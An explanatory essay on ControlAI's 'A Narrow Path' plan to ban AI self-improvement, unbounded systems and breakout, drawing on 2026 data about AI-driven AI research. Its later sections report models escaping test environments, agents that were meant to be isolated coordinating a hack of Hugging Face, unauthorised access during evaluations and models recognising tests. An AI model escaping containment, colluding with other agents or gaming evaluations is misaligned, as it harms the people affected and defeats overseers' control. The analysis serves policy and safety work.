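# "A Narrow Path": ControlAI's 2024 plan to license frontier AI and limit its spread

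## What ControlAI proposed in October 2024

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, sets out how governments could keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks, for at least 20 years. Countries would first ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development and license other work on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Next, they would create an international body to hold one another to those rules. Scientists would then work out how to build very capable AI that people can control.

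Several AI companies openly pursue superintelligence, and prominent researchers and some of the companies' chief executives have warned that it could lead to human extinction. Before ControlAI wrote its plan, governments had responded, but mostly without legal force. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 governments agreed to intervene in AI development that posed severe risks, and leading companies made commitments of their own. Those commitments remained voluntary, a central complaint of ControlAI's later briefing paper, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. *A Narrow Path* would replace them with law. This raises a particular difficulty for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a regulator withdraws the licence.

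### The authors and their premise

ControlAI is a non-profit company in the UK and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the US, a tax status that leaves room for lobbying. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group drafts bills, runs media campaigns and tries to influence policymakers. Andrea Miotti founded and leads it. The group's newsletter carried the plan on 2 October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. Five days later, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) summarised it in *A Narrow Path* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. (davekasten is a forum handle, and Tolga is Tolga Bilge, a policy researcher at ControlAI.) They wrote their proposals for policymakers to act on.

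*A Narrow Path* bases its whole plan on one claim: "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us." Miotti defended the claim later that month in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. In Miotti's account, developers run a mathematical procedure that finds a working system, rather than designing a modern model part by part. They then discover what it can do, sometimes a year after its release. To make it behave, they mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people like and penalises those they dislike. Miotti compares this to using candy and a stick to train an animal one does not understand. The trainer sees better behaviour during training but learns little about what the animal will do elsewhere.

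Docker objected that ChatGPT already seemed helpful and reasonably aligned with its users. Miotti was happy with its answers too, but replied that the companies were moving from chatbots to agents that act in the world on their own. All of this supports the claim that nobody has shown how to control such systems, but it does not establish that losing control would kill everyone. Miotti describes that as a belief that some people do not share.

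In the comments under *A Narrow Path*, one forum reader checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction against its footnotes and judged that the footnotes supported about half of them. For the statement that people can now create AI to rival humanity, the plan cited a March 2023 magazine article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the statement was probably true but the source was useless for it. The footnotes on leaders and scientists who acknowledge an extinction risk held up better. These faults weaken the case for urgency more than they weaken the policies, because *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI carries a risk of extinction and sets out what would solve the problem. A government that rejects that assumption has little reason to adopt the policies.

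### Three phases and a 20-year test

"A Narrow Path" has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that each country should put in place immediately. Phase 1, "Stability", is international, with an inspection commission and a joint laboratory to prevent rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undermining the rules. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is the research programme for AI under human control.

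For a government, this means passing domestic bans and setting up a regulator without waiting for a treaty. Miotti had earlier put international action first. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and a co-author wanted governments to found a multinational consortium that would enforce a worldwide cap on the computing power behind any one AI system. Starting at home lets a single willing country begin, but it also leaves that country exposed. Miotti concedes, when discussing how AI spreads, that a government that limits itself while others rush ahead will start to doubt that its limits are worthwhile. Phase 0 therefore provides time for Phase 1 but cannot replace it.

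The research phase is numbered last, but it must start before the other two finish. Miotti includes the new science in the work people must complete within the 20 years, and wants government AI safety institutes to start on the measurements now.

Docker, who interviewed Miotti for the Future of Life Institute, asked why "A Narrow Path" aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years rather than five or 50. Miotti called the number "a forcing function" because it requires precision. Policy proposals tend to be vague, and people can agree that each one would help a little without finding out whether all of them together would be enough. With a number, readers can ask whether they expect the full set of measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. If they don't, the plan needs another measure. Miotti compares the exercise to working through a mathematical proof.

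A cap on computing power alone fails this test, because methods improve and the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year. Miotti cites the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a better way to use training computation that brought large gains without requiring more of it. A cap on training would also miss the gains made by OpenAI's o1 model, new at the time, which improved its answers by computing for longer after training had ended. "A Narrow Path" therefore adds conditions that do not depend on counting computation. One commenter on the forum post still considered better algorithms the plan's main weakness, arguing that governments cannot easily block them by monitoring large data centres.

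The test is only partly like a proof, because its result is ControlAI's forecast about its own plan. Still, it gives critics something specific to dispute.

Miotti gives practical reasons for choosing 20 years. Governments move slowly, people habitually underestimate how long projects take, and those who know how institutions are built tend to find 20 years too short. "A Narrow Path" forecasts superintelligence within three to 15 years. The low end reflects a recent statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the high end allows for a slowdown in the gains from building ever larger models. The rules would therefore have to last through that whole period and for five years beyond it.

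### What the plan restricts and what it leaves alone

Phase 0 sets four safety conditions. No AI may improve another AI, though this rule applies only to "found systems", ControlAI's term for AI produced by mathematical optimisation instead of human programming. No AI may be capable of escaping the physical or virtual environment in which its developer runs it. No AI may be "unbounded", so its developer must be able to show in advance which dangerous things it will not do. Finally, no AI may exceed a limit on general intelligence, which regulators would approximate using computing power and enforce through licences. In ControlAI's later brief, these licences cover training, large computing facilities and applications.

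"A Narrow Path" uses computing power as a proxy for intelligence because nobody can yet measure intelligence directly, whereas anyone with access to the machines can count the arithmetic they do. A model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second, so FLOP is like distance travelled and FLOP/s is like speed. A data centre running at 10^18 FLOP/s for ten million seconds, or about 116 days, would use 10^25 FLOP to train a model. A regulator can limit either the total FLOP used in a training run or the FLOP/s of a data centre.

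The weights are the result of all that computation, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. Miotti prefers this term to "open source" because most such releases don't let people reproduce the model at home, and few people have the computing power of a company like Meta anyway. This limitation hardly matters for the plan, since someone who has downloaded a working copy doesn't need to reproduce it.

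Publication therefore counts as a form of proliferation, an arms-control term that here means the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors or countries, whether by publication, theft, sale or independent development. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti argues that the chance of something going wrong grows with the number of people and states who hold the system. Miotti considers free distribution untenable past some level of capability.

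The plan would leave most software alone. ControlAI does not want to regulate programs that people write by hand, even when one such program optimises another. Narrow AI would also stay legal. Miotti's examples are an image model that looks for cancer in scans and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which is superhuman at that task and has no ability outside it. Miotti expects that, even without superintelligence, the AI that remains legal would at current rates of progress automate the vast majority of labour and transform education and work within five to ten years. The exemptions would help makers of general-purpose chatbots less because, as one reader pointed out under the forum post, ChatGPT also runs on weights that an optimisation procedure found.

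### Phase 2: measuring intelligence and building AI that is safe by design

Many of the plan's measures would be unnecessary if scientists could say at what level of intelligence a system becomes superintelligent. A government could then set a limit below that level, with a safety margin like those engineers use for bridges, and permit everything under the limit. Miotti described this to the Future of Life Institute interviewer as the simple solution. Because scientists can't yet identify that level, ControlAI wants Phase 2 to produce a theory of intelligence and a metrology, or science of measurement, for it.

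Miotti expects the measurement of intelligence to develop as the measurement of temperature did. People could at first judge temperature only by sensation, such as by putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and they gradually developed scales and instruments. Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. In his view, it is a physical phenomenon like any other, and people will learn to measure it through similarly patient work.

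Docker suggested that AI researchers already had something of the kind in their scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Miotti answered that these are empirical observations with no theory beneath them. A developer can use them to predict that ten times the computing power will produce a stronger model, but not the point at which the model will write code as well as a given human programmer or begin to persuade people.

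Miotti also distrusts the standard benchmarks. Developers optimise for these tests, and sometimes train on the questions themselves, until the scores mean little. The results also compare AIs with each other, but policymakers need to know how AIs compare with people. Miotti wants economists and computer scientists to give AIs the same tasks that remote workers do and record exactly where the AIs fail. A useful finding would be, for example, that a model can do 80 or 90 percent of a salesperson's job.

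Such tests are feasible, and governments would learn a good deal from them. A general science of intelligence would be much harder to develop. Unlike temperature, intelligence may not be a single quantity. AlphaFold is a reason for doubt, since no one number describes a system that beats every human at one task and cannot attempt others. If ability comes in many separate kinds, researchers could still catalogue the dangerous ones, but they could not set a single limit with a safety margin below it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contains a more modest version of the idea, listing metrology for AI risk assessment as a research area, which would measure risk rather than intelligence.

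Docker also objected that engineers built and sold steam engines by tinkering, improved them after some failed, and developed the theory only later. Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory, and are doing so, but argued that they cannot make it safe that way. Survivors of a factory explosion or a plane crash can learn from it and try again, but a technology that could kill everyone allows no second attempt. Miotti's counterexample was the atomic bomb, whose makers worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and could calculate whether it would because they had nuclear physics. The example also counts somewhat against the hopes for Phase 2, since by Miotti's own account some later detonations were far larger than their designers had predicted, even with a mature theory.

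The other half of the phase is engineering. A developer would specify precisely what a system must and must not do, and prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already apply such formal methods to some military helicopter and nuclear software, though the process is very slow. Miotti does not expect a complete proof for a whole AI system soon. A first step would be to prove things about its core components under stated assumptions, such as limited computing power and no internet access. Miotti cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, as a sign that narrow AI could do much of the work. He cites as another sign the work on a specification language for AI at ARIA, a British government research agency with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

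Success would bring what "A Narrow Path" calls transformative AI, a tool that can automate whatever people choose to automate. Societies would still have to decide which work to keep for humans and how to share the wealth, and whoever controlled the technology would by default hold enormous economic and military power. The technology could also be misused. A much stronger AlphaFold for chemistry and biology could help someone design a new pathogen even if it never acted against its makers. Miotti therefore expects limits on distribution to continue after the control problem is solved, with the joint laboratory sharing some of its results only with the governments of participating countries.

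## Banning AI systems that improve other AI systems

The first safety condition in Phase 0 forbids AI from improving other AI. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that no safety regime could work without this ban, because a system that can improve itself or its successors can get past every other limit. Suppose a government caps the computation used in a training run, and a model then discovers a training method that gets twice as much out of the same computation. The developer's next model complies with the cap but is more capable than the government meant to allow. Limits that rely on testing fail in a similar way, since inspectors can test only the current model, not the one it later helps to build.

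Miotti also worries that AIs could improve one another too fast for people to keep up, especially as people don't understand even today's systems. The result would be an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a more capable successor.

The plan still lets human researchers develop better training methods, so the ban can't stop a cap on computation from becoming less effective over the years. At best, it slows the decline enough for a regulator to notice and lower the cap. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. It restricts the research itself, whoever does it, including work on decentralised training methods and more efficient AI chips. An international agency would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must prevent.

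Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that self-improvement is as likely as most people assume, because an AI capable of it would have much the same reasons as humans to fear a more powerful system, even an improved version of itself. If so, Salib concludes, regulators should focus more on the other risks. But this argument is about what an AI would choose to do, so it applies less to a company whose staff use one model to work on the next, which is the case ControlAI most wants to prevent.

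### Which cases the ban covers

ControlAI's ban would apply only when one "found system", an AI produced by mathematical optimisation, improves another. ControlAI limited the ban in this way to target the most dangerous cases and spare ordinary software. An ordinary training run would stay legal under this definition because hand-written code adjusts the model's weights.

Miotti and Docker, the interviewer, discussed several cases:

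| Activity | Does one found system improve another? | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 helps considerably to develop GPT-5 | Yes | Prohibited; the clear target |
| A researcher has a language model write code and uses it to improve the company's models | To some degree | Unsettled; courts would decide |
| People improve an AI themselves | No, people do the improving | Legal |
| Hand-written code optimises other hand-written code | No, neither is a found system | Legal |
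| A chipmaker uses AI to design chips | No, the product is hardware | Legal |
| An AI transcribes a meeting of AI developers | Hardly | Legal |

The definition only partly explains these distinctions. It shows why people and hand-written code are exempt from the ban, but transcription and code-writing both use a found system in the development of another. They differ in how much the model contributes, which the definition gives no way to measure, and Miotti's word for the prohibited amount was "considerably".

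Applied literally, the definition would also ban the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method companies use to control how chatbots behave. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Both models are found systems, and one improves the other.

Docker brought up the case of a researcher who uses a language model to write code, giving OpenAI as an example. Miotti did not place the case firmly on either side of the line. He said that any legal definition has edge cases, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling the public that their current systems sped up the engineers building the next ones. He thought the danger grew as people delegated more work to machines they did not understand. In his view, the law should forbid full recursive self-improvement, in which machines do all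 the work of building their successors, and courts would settle the less clear cases. He also thought companies should have protocols to prevent full recursive self-improvement and should teach their employees that it is dangerous.

Courts can reasonably settle edge cases when these are rare and a wrong decision does limited damage. But a researcher using a coding assistant is no longer a rare case, and Miotti wants this ban because the process could move too fast for humans to oversee. Courts usually rule after the event, often years after, so a regulator would need to give binding answers before a project began.

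### The dispute on LessWrong

In a comment on ControlAI's summary of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that this condition was not worth including. The reader said that it addressed few dangers the other three conditions missed, or addressed them ineffectively, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a plan with a lower "safety tax", meaning a smaller sacrifice of useful AI for safety. That plan would keep the other three conditions and rely more on policies that respond to dangers as they appear.

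ControlAI answered the concern that this condition is too onerous by pointing to the detailed policy in Phase 0. It said the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software untouched.

The reply was that the definition seemed to cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, which would still make the ban fairly onerous.

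The two sides disagreed because one was counting found systems and the other was counting the uses that the ban would prohibit. Nearly every useful AI system is a found system, but the ban outlaws only using one to improve another. It would not cover someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a contract. ControlAI's "very small subset" is plausible as a share of all AI use. But the ban would cover much of the daily work at companies that build frontier models, and those companies would fight it hardest.

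ControlAI's reply addressed the burden of the ban but not the complaint that it adds little safety. Regulators can't measure a model's general ability and stop development in time. If they could, they would hardly need a separate rule about self-improvement. The plan instead uses computing power as a proxy for ability, and self-improvement is the quickest way for that proxy to fail. The ban therefore adds some safety, provided a regulator can enforce it.

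Enforcement depends on definitions, and these drew criticism again in June 2025, when Apart Research, an AI safety group, ran a hackathon to find weaknesses in ControlAI's policies. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed six of the policies, began by correcting vague definitions, and judged that the policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

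OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives figures for the work that the company's researchers delegate to AI agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

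These figures are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed over the period. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Success rates also varied widely by type of work: *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

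OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, some of whom complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This is very close to the one case that Miotti was sure the law should prevent, in which GPT-4 helps considerably with GPT-5.

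Anthropic instead tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using an index it published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in each on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration between Claude and a person, and none was fully autonomous.

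Neither company's figures show directly how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying that question at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but it had no controlled experiment to separate that from other causes.

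METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from METR's results that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls the extrapolation naive. It holds only if gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to the vaguer parts of research, where OpenAI's researchers still found the agents weak. Even so, a government drafting the ban should expect the share of work the ban covers to grow while parliament debates it.

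### What a regulator would have to forbid

ControlAI's later brief gives a regulator two versions of the rule. In its list of prohibited capabilities, ControlAI writes that AI systems should not improve or develop others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". This wording drops the term "found systems" and the clear exemption for hand-written software. The word "particularly" means the rule still covers such software, but as a lower priority. In the list of the regulator's duties, however, ControlAI asks it to prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", which is far narrower.

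The ban's effect would depend heavily on how much AI involvement it allowed. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, a ban on only fully autonomous work would have stopped none of the work measured. A ban on AI-led work would have stopped about a quarter, and one that also covered collaboration would have stopped more than nine-tenths. The LessWrong reader's dilemma, that the ban would be either too weak or too unpopular, describes the two ends of this range quite well.

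The middle version best fits Miotti's word "considerably". To enforce it now, a regulator would have to forbid researchers from giving a trained model a whole task, such as designing an experiment, writing training code or interpreting results, when the output is used to develop another model. Researchers could still use AI to search the literature, transcribe meetings or suggest a line of code. OpenAI would have to abandon its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and both companies would have to return to people the work that agents now do.

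Some of that work makes models safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. A regulator would have to decide whether an agent that makes a model less deceptive "improves" it in the prohibited sense. An exemption for safety research would be sensible, but companies would have a strong incentive to stretch it, because they often learn from the same experiment how to make a model both safer and more capable.

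The ban would also reach far beyond the large companies. In the brief, ControlAI applies its prohibitions to models below the computing thresholds for licences, with penalties that include criminal prosecution. Taken literally, the rule covers a student who uses a chatbot to write code for adapting a small downloaded model. No regulator could police that, and it poses little danger. Setting a minimum size for the model under development would solve most of the problem, but regulators would have another threshold to revise as methods improve.

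Experts have not agreed on where to draw the line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* started from the lack of consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If that threshold had been law, Anthropic might have been breaking it without the company or regulators being sure.

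### What inspectors could examine, and how evasion would show

Companies already collect most of what inspectors would examine. OpenAI's September report drew on logs of agent use, an automated classification of each session's purpose, and records of how much computing power each class of model received. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Inspectors could use such logs to measure how much work researchers delegated, but not how much that work contributed to the next model. To measure that contribution, they would have to trace changes in a model's training code and data back to the sessions that produced them. They should also grade a sample of tasks themselves, since Anthropic's index relies on Claude to assess Claude.

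Staff surveys would be a poor substitute. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

So far, companies have accepted outside scrutiny on their own terms. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The published assessment also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers. A regulator would need a legal right to see all of this and a duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

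OpenAI would accept part of this. It wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Neither position is a ban, but a government could sensibly start with mandatory reporting, because it would produce the records that a ban needs.

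A company could evade a ban by moving the work to other models. In OpenAI's data, work moved easily even though the company was following its safety rules. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. An inspector who watched only the restricted model would have seen a steep fall in activity, while the total hardly changed. Inspectors would therefore need records for every model a company uses, including those it rents from competitors.

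If the law required a person to lead each task, companies could also keep people in the process for show, with employees approving an agent's work without reading it. When people do supervise agents, records show them intervening. In OpenAI's data for the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Inspectors would have reason to look closer if approvals took seconds, or if corrections dropped suddenly and a better model didn't explain the drop.

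The hardest case would be a developer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private machines to help build another. No outside provider would have a log, and the developer could delete its own. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect signs, such as progress that the developer's staff and computing power could not explain. METR's assessment is a test of this kind, but because its estimates vary, it would better justify an inspection than a penalty. Insiders might supply the proof needed for a penalty. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, favours disclosure and preparation, and its 23 measures include protection for whistleblowers. A ban that covered private machines would depend on that protection even more than the paper's approach does.

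## Requiring developers to show what a system will not do

ControlAI's rule against "unbounded" AI covers what an AI system might do once built, whereas the ban on self-improvement limits how companies may build models. The rule puts the burden on developers to show what their systems will not do.

A regulator would first name a capability of concern. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti gives the examples of helping to develop biological weapons and assisting with classified information about nuclear weapons. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to argue, with evidence, that the system will not use that capability. Without a valid argument, the developer could not deploy the system, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

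ControlAI calls this argument a safety justification, and engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For example, the objective might be that a model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and offer test results and records of its training data as evidence. The scope would state when the argument holds, for instance only while nobody trains the model further.

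Miotti would let developers choose their own methods so that they could invent better ones. But a developer would have to argue only about capabilities already on the regulator's list, so whenever people discovered a new ability in a released model, the regulator would have to extend the list and reopen the cases of models already in use.

### Before deployment or before development

Miotti and ControlAI have applied this requirement at different stages. In 2023, *Taking control* asked companies to demonstrate safety before they developed "critical systems". The 2024 plan requires a valid justification before deployment, and Miotti described it that way in the interview. In a later, stricter brief, ControlAI writes that systems without a safety case should not be "developed or deployed".

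A model can do harm before anyone releases it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It rates catastrophic harm from use outside the company as unlikely compared with harm from use inside it. Several AI systems have also broken into outside computers while developers or evaluators were testing them. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered those tests.

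A ban on development raises a difficulty because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to argue from its design, including the data it will learn from and the tools it will have. Feakins and colleagues think developers should be doing this anyway, and criticise existing AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not only because a test flight ended without a crash. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* also calls for states to intervene earlier. It adds that a model which continues to learn after release may change so much that its original safety tests no longer apply.

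A regulator could combine the two versions by requiring a preliminary argument before training and a full one before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model.

### From cancer scans to chemistry

Miotti's easiest case is a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, that looks for cancer in scans. It was trained only on pictures of cancer, can only output text, and has no way to run code, so its developer can be confident that it will not hack other systems or improve itself. For AlphaFold, which is also narrow but far more powerful, Miotti would accept a very confident estimate instead of certainty, especially if nobody connects it to tools that could do other things.

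This argument covers only capabilities outside protein folding. If the regulator listed pathogen design, a danger Miotti sees in a stronger AlphaFold, the developer could not just reply that the system works only on proteins. It would need another argument, perhaps about who may use the system and how the system screens their requests.

Docker suggested that "unbounded" was another word for general, but Miotti disagreed. He thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too, although nobody has done it and it might not be possible for a full superintelligence. He hopes for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and for new ways of designing and training models. His simple example is a general model whose developer can guarantee that it was trained on no chemical data. If the model also had not worked out chemistry from the rest of its training,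 Miotti would count that as enough proof.

Filtering chemistry out of the training data would be the easier half of that proof, but chemistry turns up in news reports, cookbooks, crime novels and product labels, and a general model combines what it learns from many places. Even a perfect filter would not show what the model could do if a user gave it a chemistry textbook. The model would also be unable to help chemistry students and drug researchers, and few developers would accept that commercial loss voluntarily.

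Any other argument is hard to make with current training methods, because developers cannot calculate a model's abilities in advance and discover them only after training.

Miotti's examples all concern things that a system cannot do. The brief's wording is more permissive, because it defines a safety case as a robust argument that the AI "won't use" the capabilities of concern. A developer could therefore deploy a model with a dangerous ability if it could show that the model would reliably not use it. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, developers can argue that current systems lack dangerous abilities, but for significantly more dangerous systems they would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the system will not use the abilities it has. It is much harder to show that a system will not use an ability than that it lacks one, since good behaviour in a test may not carry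 over to untested situations.

### Systems that leave their environment

The plan also bans breakout, because a safety justification means little if the system can escape the conditions that the justification assumes. Miotti compares a system capable of breakout to a prisoner who can open the cell door. A company would have to show that it was not intentionally building such a system. If the company discovered the ability anyway, it would have to remove or constrain that ability, and if it could not, Miotti thinks the system "shouldn't be around".

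Docker asked whether companies needed a law for this, since a hedge fund, for example, would face legal trouble if it lost control of its trading model. Miotti replied that companies also have a short-term reason to take the risk, because a system with access to everything can solve more of their problems. He saw a strong case for legal liability but also wanted compulsory rules, since competition and accidents can defeat good intentions.

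The brief extends the ban to systems that can access external networks "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe. A broad reading of the clause would let the regulator object to any agent with a web browser and an email account.

A recent test shows why permission alone is a poor safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers' use.

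Other incidents bear on whether developers can contain their systems. Miotti cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model got past one layer of its test environment to finish a task that was otherwise impossible, though it never left the server. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 700 found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). If OpenAI had needed a safety justification for these agents, it would probably have cited their isolation as evidence.

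A breakout can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set containing an incident from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The wider search suggests that severe incidents were few, but in January the company could not have soundly argued that its model was contained.

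Companies also have an interest in how such events are classified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety. Calvin objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that hacking incidents involving Claude were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Miotti had argued in 2024 that outside inspectors should decide whether an event counts as a breakout, because people will always dispute it.

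Those inspectors would have to judge the model and its environment together, since a model that is good at hacking may escape a weak environment but not a strong one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, suggest starting with the environment because researchers understand models' capabilities and inclinations poorly. They would limit the settings a system works in, the tools and resources it can reach, and its permission to use them. A developer would check each form of access and grant only what the task required. A regulator could apply the brief's clause on authorised access in much the same way.

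Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to remove the danger. Economic pressure will encourage companies to grant wider access, and a future system might manipulate its users into granting more. Even if researchers solved alignment, systems could still malfunction in ways developers would struggle to rule out in advance.

### How close Anthropic has come to the standard

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published example of the argument ControlAI wants, though it covers misalignment in general rather than one named capability. It assesses the risk that the company's deployed models will take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rates that risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

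The August 2026 report builds a longer argument from eight main claims. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. If they did have such a misalignment, the report says Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Among the ways the report says it could be wrong is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good test results weaker evidence.

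Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

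They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This would be the most serious problem under ControlAI's rule, because methods that might have cleared a dangerous model provide only weak evidence that this one is safe.

Whether Anthropic's models would pass therefore depends on what the regulator asks for. They would probably pass if it asked only whether catastrophic harm was unlikely, but they would fail if it asked, as the brief does, for a robust argument that they will not misuse their abilities. Passing would also become harder over time, because a pass would rest on limits that each new model is likely to exceed.

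The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A regulator with access to the models and records could reach a firmer conclusion, in either direction.

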